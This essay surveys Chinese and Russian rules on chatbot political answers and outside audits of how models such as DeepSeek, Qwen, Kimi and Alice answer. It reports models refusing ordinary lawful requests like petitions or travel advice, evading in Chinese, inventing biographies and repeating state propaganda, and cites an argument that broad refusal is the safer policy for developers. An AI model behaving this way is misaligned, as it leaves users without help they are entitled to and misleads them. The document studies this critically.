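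The test leaves companies considerable discretion. They write both question banks themselves, and the main rule is that a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. A cautious company can treat any question about the killings of 1989 as one to refuse. Neither document defines a refusal, so an assessor might also accept a reply that changes the subject, such as OpenAI's example of a tourist's description of Tiananmen Square. The documents also don't prescribe what the model should say. The refusal test only counts refusals, while Article 4 and the list of risks limit an answer's content.

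The standard's accuracy rule doesn't help much here. It requires providers to bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The two match on questions like the boiling point of water, but on political questions "mainstream perception" may simply mean the official view. OpenAI's "level of acceptance" has the same weakness.

### Protections for users in the same rules

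A defender of epistemic autonomy would welcome many of these rules. Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health at every stage, from choosing the data to running the service. Providers must also make their services more transparent and their answers more accurate. Article 7 requires them to improve the truth, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Article 18 gives users the right to complain to the authorities.

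Under the standard, users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, and the switch should be no more than four clicks from the main screen. Companies also need people's consent before training on their personal information. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each kind of discrimination, the same minimum as for subversion. Its limit on refusals also protects people from assistants that refuse ordinary questions out of caution.

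But some of these protections conflict with the political duties, which tend to take precedence. It is hard to see how a company can make its training data more diverse and objective on Chinese politics after removing everything that might harm the nation's image. Article 11 requires providers to keep conversations confidential, but this protection is also limited because Article 14 requires them to report users who break the law.

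### Companion chatbots and other additions

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. Jiang (2026) reported in the China Daily article *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to maintain an emotional relationship with users. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that regulators now look beyond content to how such systems affect people's psychology and relationships.

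Providers of AI companions must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Companions must not produce content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, as Xinhua reported in Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). An essay from Fudan University, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), names emotional dependence as one of the growing risks behind the rules.

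These are real dangers to a person's judgement, and someone who confides in a companion every night is easier to influence than someone who looks up a date. But the same rules also control content, and Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures* places the prohibitions in Article 8. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the December 2025 draft went further and would have required providers to train companions on data that conformed to the core values and to traditional Chinese culture. The firm also read the draft as expecting services to support users' autonomy and wellbeing. Reducing emotional dependence would make users freer, but a companion trained on state-approved values could still influence them through the attachment that remains.

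Chinese legal scholars have criticised the measures on narrower grounds. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the definitions imprecise, the regulated parties unclear and the criteria for vulnerable groups too crude. They propose that the rules take users' mental condition into account and give direct and indirect providers different duties.

The authorities also enforce the rules after launch. In July 2026 the regulator reported on the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI. It had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The totals don't show how much of this was political and how much was fraud or pornography. The bulletin also reports that the government is speeding up work on a general AI law, so the interim rules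 may not be final.

### The Chinese argument for ideological security

The official purpose of the Interim Measures is to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against attack, as CSET's translators point out. This makes it more natural to put a wrong medical answer and an insult to the nation on one list of risks. The state also wants chatbots to produce positive content as well as avoid forbidden content. Article 5 of the Measures encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" material, and under TC260-003, providers were to check users' messages in every conversation to guide the model towards positive replies.

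Yang Xiaotong, a philosopher at Zhejiang University, argues in the journal *Marxism Studies* that no language model is neutral, because language carries values and a model learns from whatever text is plentiful. English makes up 59.8% of the text on the internet and Chinese 1.3%, according to a report by Alibaba's research institute that Yang cites. Yang concludes that models such as ChatGPT spread a Western-centred outlook while appearing objective, and that Marxist ideas become less visible and then lose authority because they are scarce in the data.

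Yang also argues that a chatbot that talks like a friend can win people's trust and slip values into the conversation, and that personalised feeds weaken a society's shared values by showing people only what they already like. Western countries, Yang warns, could use deepfakes to present colonial rule as the spread of civilisation and undermine formerly colonised peoples' memory of their liberation. Yang writes of "cognitive hegemony" and "cognitive colonisation" rather than using the military term "cognitive warfare", but these terms likewise treat influence over what people think as a form of domination.

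Much of this would persuade a liberal critic of Silicon Valley. Yang worries that people who rely on machines to think for them lose their critical sense, and wants more transparent algorithms, better digital education and annotators from many social groups. The evidence for ideological influence is weaker. Yang doesn't test any chatbots, and each language's share of the internet doesn't by itself show what a model will say about Taiwan or trade unions. If the problem is a shortage of Chinese text, the obvious remedy is to add more of every kind, including text that contradicts the Party's views.

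Yang's main remedy would instead make mainstream ideology, meaning the Party's, the core standard for selecting data, and build guidance on the core socialist values into the chatbot's interface so that conversation spreads them gently. Yang credits DeepSeek and other Chinese models with combining visible value labels with *yinxing* ("hidden" or "implicit") semantic encoding. Yang also uses *yinxing* for the bias in the training data of models such as ChatGPT, and a user who cannot detect that American influence would be no more likely to detect the Chinese one.

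## How Chinese-developed models answer political questions

Chinese companies report the results of their pre-launch tests to the regulator, not the public. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who ask the models large sets of questions and sort the replies into answers, refusals and evasions.

### The same request in three places

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested four models from China, four from the United States and two small open-weight ones. They wrote 216 requests in which an "ordinary citizen" asks for help with a peaceful, lawful political task, such as writing a petition about the minimum wage or a newspaper article about the rules for public assemblies. Each request has three versions, one set in Chinese cities, one in the cities of a foreign democracy and one in invented towns. Only the place names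 and the name of the government change. A model that is only cautious about politics in general should refuse all three versions about equally often.

In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. The American models refused 22.9%, 0% and 0.3% respectively. The Chinese model Kimi gave a practical framework to a user who wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

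| Model | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign democracy | Extra refusals when the request involves organising others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 19 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 42 points |
| All four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 27 points |
| All four American models | 22.9% | 0% | 14.5 points |

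Doubao, the assistant of TikTok's owner ByteDance, greatly raises the average refusal rate for requests about foreign democracies. The other three Chinese models refused only about 12% of these requests, so they handled French or Canadian politics much as an American model would.

AI reviewers sorted the replies, but people who checked a sample of 480 without knowing the AI labels found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries.

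A more serious difficulty is that the same words can describe different situations. A third of the topics concern elections, including voter-ID rules in Harbin and a redistricting plan in Kunming, and a model might refuse these because they don't fit Chinese politics. Organising a demonstration is also far riskier in Shanghai than in Atlanta, even if the request calls it lawful. Concern for the user's safety could explain why the American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests about China and almost none of the others. But the American models received the same wording, and their gap in refusal rates between China and a foreign democracy was 23 points, compared with 62 for the Chinese models.

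### Organising and opinion

The last column of the table covers collective-action potential, political scientists' term for the extent to which a message helps people organise, coordinate or mobilise others, as opposed to expressing a view. Liu and colleagues build on earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together. Rulers can use criticism to learn which officials are corrupt and which policies are failing. But a crowd is dangerous to them even if it gathers for a cause they like, because people can see how many others will turn out.

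As the same logic would predict, the Chinese models refused requests to organise in the government's favour, such as by holding a rally, more often than requests to express an opinion in its favour, such as in an article. Averaged over all three places, the refusal rates were 53.7% and 23.6%. For opposition to the government, they were 65.7% and 41.7%. A user who wanted to rally support for a policy was therefore more likely to be refused than one who wanted to criticise it in writing.

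The result doesn't hold for DeepSeek, which refused so many requests about China that organising made no difference to its refusal rate. Some of the effect may also come from a general tendency to refuse requests about organising. To check this, the study included non-political requests, such as help with a charity book drive for a library, and organising raised refusals of these by only 8 points. Organising appears to raise refusals more when the request is political, but this comparison rests on four models and 12 non-political requests, and the stricter of two statistical tests doesn't confirm it.

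The models also allowed less criticism than the social media censors had. They refused 42% of requests to write something critical, although none of these involved organising. Misclassification probably doesn't explain the refusals, because when the researchers asked DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi only to classify the requests, the three models correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical opinion pieces as non-mobilising. Doubao refused to label requests about political organising in China in 61 of 72 attempts, but labelled every request about a charity event.

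Liu and colleagues suggest that broad refusal is the safer policy for a developer, because the authorities punish companies for letting forbidden content through but rarely for blocking too much. The Chinese standard's limit on refusals does little to change this incentive, because a company that writes its own test questions can leave out requests for help with a petition.

When a model refuses to help with a petition, the user loses a practical service. The opinion-piece request in the experiment was to gather statistics, weigh sources and answer opposing arguments, so a user who is refused that help loses a way of working out what they think. In both cases, the user at least knows that the model refused.

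### Fewer open refusals in Chinese

Users who write in Chinese are less likely to know that a model treats requests about China differently. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models, a request that involved organising raised the refusal rate by 29 points, close to the earlier 27. But the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 points to 18.

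This is partly because the models evaded more often in Chinese, where deflections and heavily hedged replies made up 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. If these replies also count as failures to help, the gap between China and foreign countries grows to 32 points, still much smaller than in English. The 23% may understate the evasion, because the researchers classified as refusals any replies that only sent the user to official channels.

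One would expect this result from a standard that limits refusals and also restricts what an answer may contain, but the experiment can't show that the standard caused it. The Chinese-language results are preliminary, but they give auditors a reason to test in the language of the people affected. An auditor who counts only open refusals in English will miss much of what a reader in Chengdu experiences. In any language, a model that refuses a request will often answer a reworded version.

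### Missing and false facts

People more often ask a chatbot who somebody was or what happened than ask it for help with a petition. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones on questions of this kind. They drew their 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. Thirty were on less sensitive subjects. Each model normally answered all the questions 100 times.

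In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when they did not refuse.

Pan and Xu then counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%, while the American models ranged from 6% to 10%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were in the same range as the American models. BaiChuan mostly refused to answer, while DeepSeek refused less but got more wrong. This difference may be a coincidence, given how few models were tested, but DeepSeek's pattern is worse for users.

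The inaccurate answers took three forms:

- **Disputing the question.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China identified him as one.
- **Leaving out the main point.** Asked about internet censorship, a model said that the government manages the internet according to law and creates a "clean space". It didn't mention the firewall.
- **Making something up.** A model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

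Censors probably did not intend the answer about Liu Xiaobo. Models invent things when their training text contains too little about a subject, and a developer who removes a dissident from that text creates this condition. An invented biography lacks the signs by which a reader who knows the government's style can recognise official wording.

Censorship can also affect questions that aren't political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong. They point out that people who already know about a banned subject often ask about it to test the chatbot and lose little when it refuses. Refusals mainly harm people who ask because they don't know, much as Bracker and van Woudenberg's account of competence would predict.

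The study is partly out of date, because Pan and Xu drew up the questions in June 2023 and three of the four Chinese models are from that year. They detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short replies, so a long evasion would not count as a refusal.

### State media in the training text

The American models used for comparison so far are not entirely free of Chinese state influence. Their developers train them on text from the open internet, and a good deal of the Chinese-language text there comes from Chinese state media.

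*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) compared a large public collection of Chinese training text with newspaper articles that followed a government script and news from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents in the collection, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this state material, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still leave most of the matching documents in the collection.

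OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included state media. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training text.

The researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on more of this text to find out whether it changes a model's answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect,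 so the state's wording seems to matter.

The commercial models tended to answer more favourably to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine human assistants pick the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. In a similar test with an AI judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

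This also happens outside China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English. This cross-country result is only a correlation. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, regardless of what the state does, but the Llama experiment makes it unlikely that this explains the whole effect.

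A person in Singapore who asks an American assistant about Xi Jinping in Chinese may therefore get an answer that leans somewhat towards the Chinese government's line, though no government ordered this and the developer did not intend it. The developers' tests of political bias would not detect it because they centre on American politics. The finding also complicates Yang Xiaotong's complaint that the scarcity of Chinese text tilts models towards the West, because much of the Chinese text on politics comes from the state and pushes answers towards Beijing's position when users ask in Chinese.

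### Whether regulation is the cause

Chinese models answer political questions differently from American ones, and Chinese law requires companies to restrict political answers. There is good evidence that the law causes the difference, but none of the experiments proves it.

Pan and Xu tested some other explanations. The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was far smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the training text alone were responsible, the Chinese models should have done much better in English, where state media make up less of that text. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much narrower on less sensitive questions, where fewer resources or different target customers should have hurt the Chinese models too. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least,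 but this may be because it was developed at a university.

In its account of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. This is direct testimony that official pressure changes what companies build, though it does not show how much.

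Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison between countries and found little. They matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election or persecuting an ethnic group, with 58 equally harmful nonpolitical requests. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and all of the others. The American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the others. The gap between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for the others.

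With only eight models, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a gap at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, also eliminates the gap. Most people would want an assistant to refuse to help with ethnic persecution, so a high refusal rate on this test is not a fault.

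The experiment with place names is much stronger, because it compares each model with itself. It shows that Chinese models treat China as a special case. It can't show why, because Chinese and American models differ in their training text, their engineers' choices and their markets, as well as in the laws that apply to them. Liu and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the three explanations they considered for why refusals extend to ordinary criticism: companies being cautious under vague rules, safety training that unintentionally affects political answers, and the influence of state media.

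Every major developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal to discuss political violence may come from safety training rather than censorship. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, proposed a way to distinguish the two. They assembled 3,600 sensitive prompts, half of them based on tweets that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold. They then used an AI model to replace each prompt with a question about whether the model under test could answer questions on the prompt's topics. Because that question is harmless, they counted a refusal to answer it as censorship.

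By this measure, most of the seven models tested censored something, including models from outside China. Qwen 2.5, for example, refused a sensitive question about China but answered the equivalent question about France. The method detects excessive caution more reliably than political motive, since a model with clumsy safety training might also refuse to discuss terrorism in any form. It also ignores slanted answers by design.

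### Tests by the US government

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, reported that three DeepSeek models had repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as a group of American models. Such answers were less common than that ratio suggests. One of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

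That December, CAISI published a second evaluation, covering Kimi K2 Thinking from the Beijing company Moonshot. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which had been the most censored Chinese model in CAISI's tests. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions between the two evaluations, so the 26% can't be compared with the earlier 12% to show that Chinese models were getting worse.

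CAISI's tests come from the US government, which has an interest in the outcome. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also decided which Chinese narratives counted as misleading. The academic studies found similar differences between Chinese and American models, and between answers in Chinese and English. This makes the direction of CAISI's results credible, though its exact ratios deserve less weight.

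CAISI's three later reports contain no score for censorship. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May (CAISI, 2026), covers capability and cost. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) adds security and safeguards against misuse. A joint British and American report on Kimi K3, published that July, covers only hacking skills.

### DeepSeek's app, its weights and a retrained copy

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It warned that tests through the developer's service might give different results, especially on safeguards. Results on censorship might also differ, as the case of DeepSeek shows.

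According to Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, DeepSeek's own app controls answers through both training that embeds the core socialist values and filters that look for keywords. When the app became popular in January 2025, users saw the filters work as it began an answer about a forbidden subject, then erased the text and suggested talking about something else. When Pan and Xu tried consumer chatbots by hand, Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes went further, proposing a new topic and then deleting the whole conversation from the user's history. Researchers who send their questions through a programming interface, as Pan and Xu did for their main results, don't see these deletions.

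The censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's open models privately, without the app's filter, according to an East Asia Forum article summarised in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). The article also says that DeepSeek's R1 model refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects. Pan and Xu measured a refusal rate of 36% for DeepSeek, but they included milder questions and didn't count deflections as refusals, so both figures can be right. A refusal rate depends on the choice of questions as much as on the model.

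Open weights also let other people undo the training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a modified version of R1. Perplexity had experts list topics that China censors and trained the model further on factual answers to questions about them. Perplexity reported that the new version answered such questions and that it could reason about as well as the original.

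Much of the censorship in R1's weights was therefore removable. How much of the information R1 already contained is less clear, because further training can add facts as well as bring out existing ones. Perplexity also replaced DeepSeek's judgement about what a factual answer on Taiwan should say with its own. DeepSeek's app gives users no choice in this, but people who prefer Perplexity's judgement can use its version, and people who distrust both companies can train their own if they have the money and skill.

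A company can also distill a Chinese model, which means training a new model on its answers without keeping its weights. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported on an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled a model for financial work from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

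CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, using AI models from four American companies as judges, and found that the censorship had not carried over. This is encouraging for businesses that build on Chinese models, but the result covers only one pair of models, and CTGT doesn't know the cause. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models.

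### Models released in 2026

Chinese developers release new models every few months, so most of the figures above describe models they have since replaced. Liu and colleagues provide some of the most recent systematic evidence because they tested Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, both released in 2026. Three other tests from the autumn of 2026 produced differing results.

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen avoided discussing Tiananmen Square and Winnie the Pooh, to whom internet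 users have compared Xi Jinping.

The testing company Vals AI found more variety when it asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Some of the Chinese models freely criticised the Chinese government. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers.

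Ozerov's scale is an imperfect measure of slant because it counts any answer that agrees with an official position as leaning towards China, even if the position is true. A model that credits the government with building a large railway network would move towards the "pro-China" end for stating a fact.

The answer from GLM-5.3 Flash is still hard to reconcile with the Chinese rule against harming the country's image. The simplest explanation is that the question was in English. A company that expects its assessors to ask in Chinese has little reason to train its model as strictly in other languages, and CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show the same difference between languages. Other possible explanations are that the developer, Z.ai, offers a different version inside China, or that assessors are more lenient than the standard's text suggests.

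## Russia's national assistants and the war in Ukraine

China wrote rules for chatbots in 2023. Russia passed a law on AI models only in July 2026, and the values test it requires has not begun. But since March 2022 Russian criminal law has limited what people may say about the war in Ukraine, and companies that run assistants in Russia have to operate under that law. Yandex, the country's largest search company, makes the assistant Alice, and Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat.

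### The official case against foreign AI

Putin has argued for Russian models mostly at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference. Daily Journal reported that in November 2023 he called Western search engines and generative models selective and biased, and said they sometimes "simply ignore and cancel Russian culture". He said this happens because a machine given a creative task uses only English-language data. According to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he wanted models rooted in Russia's traditional culture instead.

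By 2025 he was talking less about neglected culture and more about what people believe. That October he warned that copying Western technology would bring "technological and ideological dependence", according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. In November he said that language models can influence people's worldviews and shape "the semantic space of entire countries", which made them a matter of "value-based sovereignty" (quoted by the state news agency TASS). In his November 2026 speech he added that fears once based on intuition had been confirmed by research that year, Telyashev reported. The experiments by Waight and colleagues support the general claim that training text changes political answers, though the text they used came from Chinese state media.

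Putin also raised a more practical worry in 2026. He said Russia must not let someone abroad shut everything down at the press of a button, or let anyone secretly use the software for their own ends. Kommersant reported that he reminded his audience of the foreign partners who had left Russia and put businesses there in difficulty. These risks are a good reason for a country to own a model, but they have no bearing on how that model should answer political questions.

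The cultural complaint has some merit. An analyst at CEPA, an American think tank, wrote that Putin was right to be worried, because a model trained mostly on English text will probably reflect the assumptions of English-language media. The analyst asked ChatGPT in Russian about the "colour revolutions", the mass protests that brought down several post-Soviet governments. It described them as democratic movements against authoritarian regimes, whereas Russian media call them coups. Baysha and Trofimov, in *On the Ideological Biases of Generative AI*, examined ChatGPT's account of the 2013–14 protests in Kyiv and the conflict that followed, and concluded that it can reproduce a West-centred ideology in texts presented as authoritative and neutral. A user who asks about the causes of a revolution could fairly expect both accounts, and ChatGPT should give them under OpenAI's own rule on topics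 with several sides.

Adding more Russian books and archives to the training text would partly address this complaint. But the complaint is about perspective and emphasis, so it doesn't justify an assistant denying a well-documented killing.

In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) finds three recurring frames in Putin's public statements on AI. Putin presents AI as a means of gaining power over others, Western models as a danger to Russian culture, and AI in general as a way to make the state more efficient. All three frames treat AI as a matter of security and survival, and leave ethics and rights aside. Asmolov also argues that Russian talk of sovereignty nudges global debates towards state control of AI. He explains this through the Soviet idea of "reflexive control", which means shaping an adversary's perceptions so that they act as you want. The speeches are good evidence of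 how Putin frames AI, but weaker evidence of his influence on other governments, many of which have their own reasons to worry about dependence. Asmolov himself wants to keep those concerns separate from authoritarian influence.

Three serving Russian officers take the security argument further in a 2023 paper described in Small Wars Journal (2026). They define the goal of cognitive warfare as undermining trust in social processes and state institutions by changing how people think. If that is the threat, an assistant that persuasively explains the other side's case looks like a weapon, even when its explanation is accurate.

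### A values test for state-backed models

The first draft of Russia's AI law, published in March 2026, was stricter than the law that Putin signed in July. After criticism from a presidential council on civil legislation, the drafters dropped rules on liability, a category of "trusted models" and a ban on cross-border AI, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The final law consists mainly of incentives for Russian developers.

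The law covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two statuses, which the legal news agency RAPSI describes in *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026). To make a *sovereign* model, a Russian company must carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole cycle. A *national* model also needs a Russian developer, but it may build on foreign components with an open licence. Both must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass the values check, which also covers compliance with Russian law.

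Denuo mentions that businesses already build on open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. A national model based on one of them could therefore meet the test of Russian values and still have Chinese restrictions in its weights, unless the developer removes them through further training.

Only developers who want one of the statuses need to take the check, as Antipov reported in August. Passing it opens the way to state support and public procurement, according to BFM.ru (2026). The government can also name the settings in which only sovereign or national models are allowed, although systems that already use other models have until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. The law creates no new offences or penalties. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that the aim was to give Russian AI "its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax's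 *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). A company that hopes to sell to ministries and banks will find the test hard to avoid, though it may be optional for a small start-up with private customers.

In November 2026 the digital ministry published draft rules for the check on the government's portal, where the independent channel TV Rain (2026) found them. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would do the testing at the state's expense. Developers would disclose their model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access through a programming interface. The institute would then give the model test tasks and compare its replies with reference data, partly by using other AI models as graders. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

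Chinese companies test their own models, but under the Russian draft a state institute would run the test. The tasks would also be published, though no more than once a year. Publication would give outsiders a list of the questions on which the state wants particular answers, which the Chinese system doesn't provide. It would also let developers train their models for the test.

Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes the law much more harshly, as programming AI "at the mathematical level" to reject or distort whatever contradicts state policy. That goes beyond the text, which only sets a condition for obtaining a status. The Center's stronger argument concerns the values themselves, which include patriotism, service to the Fatherland and historical memory. An examiner could easily apply any of these to a question about the Russian army's conduct. But the test doesn't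 start until 2027, so it can't explain how Russian assistants already answer such questions.

### The criminal law and two kinds of pressure

The older pressure comes from two offences that Russia created in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One is spreading knowingly false information about the armed forces, and the other is "discrediting" them. As enacted, discrediting brought a fine for a first offence and possible prison for a second within a year. The maximum sentence under the amendments is 15 years. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a video about Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops had killed civilians that spring.

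These offences apply to people, so a chatbot's makers can go to prison, and the AI law leaves liability to existing legislation. Chinese rules spell out the provider's responsibility, but a Russian company has to guess whether a prosecutor would treat its assistant's reply about Bucha as the company's own statement. The long prison sentences give it good reason to be cautious, either by having the assistant stay silent or by having it repeat the Defence Ministry's account.

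The same law also affects assistants through their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model built in Europe, argues that Russian-language web pages about the war disproportionately give the state's view because the law suppresses other views. A developer who collects Russian text with no political intention will therefore still collect a slanted account. TildeOpen's developers responded by filtering Russian-language text by topic and blocking known sources of disinformation. They published their reasons, which are sound, but they too are deciding which Russian views a model should learn from, and Putin could cite the project as an example of what he complains about.

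Refusing to answer questions protected the companies from prosecution, but politicians still criticised them. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, who heads the presidential Human Rights Council, criticised Alice and Marusia, the assistant of the social network VKontakte, for refusing to answer questions about Bucha and about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine that Russia claims to have annexed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Fadeyev had expected harsh Western propaganda from ChatGPT and was surprised that it gave both sides' opinions. Earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets and about statues of the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera.

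Fadeyev comes close to praising balanced presentation, but a Russian company could hardly copy ChatGPT's answer on Bucha without legal risk. An answer that follows the official line would satisfy both the prosecutor and Medvedev.

### From silence to the official line

Audits of Russian models from 2025 mostly found that they refused to answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked a range of models about political figures in several languages. GigaChat and YandexGPT, the model family behind Alice, had very high refusal rates in Russian, and they refused most often about people born in Russia. No other model in the study so clearly refused most in its own main language. Both also gave stock refusals, which suggests that the companies deliberately added a filter or rule. In some of the other refusals, the model only said it didn't know the person, which the researchers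 also counted as a refusal.

Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, blocked prompts in a similarly blunt way. In *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), researchers asked it and the American generator Midjourney for pictures of the war. Midjourney produced an image for every prompt, including prompts about invented events such as a NATO occupation of Ukraine. Kandinsky blocked 49% of the prompts, including any that contained the word "Ukraine". It even blocked some prompts about Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, although "liberation" is the Kremlin's own term. The blocking therefore looks more like a company's attempt to avoid the subject altogether than an attempt at propaganda.

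In *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, published in January 2026, Samokhodskyi tested how AI models respond to disinformation about Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. He founded Policy Genome, which carried out the audit with EU funding. He asked Claude, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Alice seven questions based on Russian propaganda narratives. One was whether the Bucha massacre was staged (Euronews, 2026). The Western models were reliable on the whole, according to a Euronews video on Dailymotion.

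Alice refused six out of seven questions (86%) in English and some in Ukrainian. In Russian it refused none, and 86% of its answers repeated state propaganda, according to figures on the Lithuanian site Respublica.

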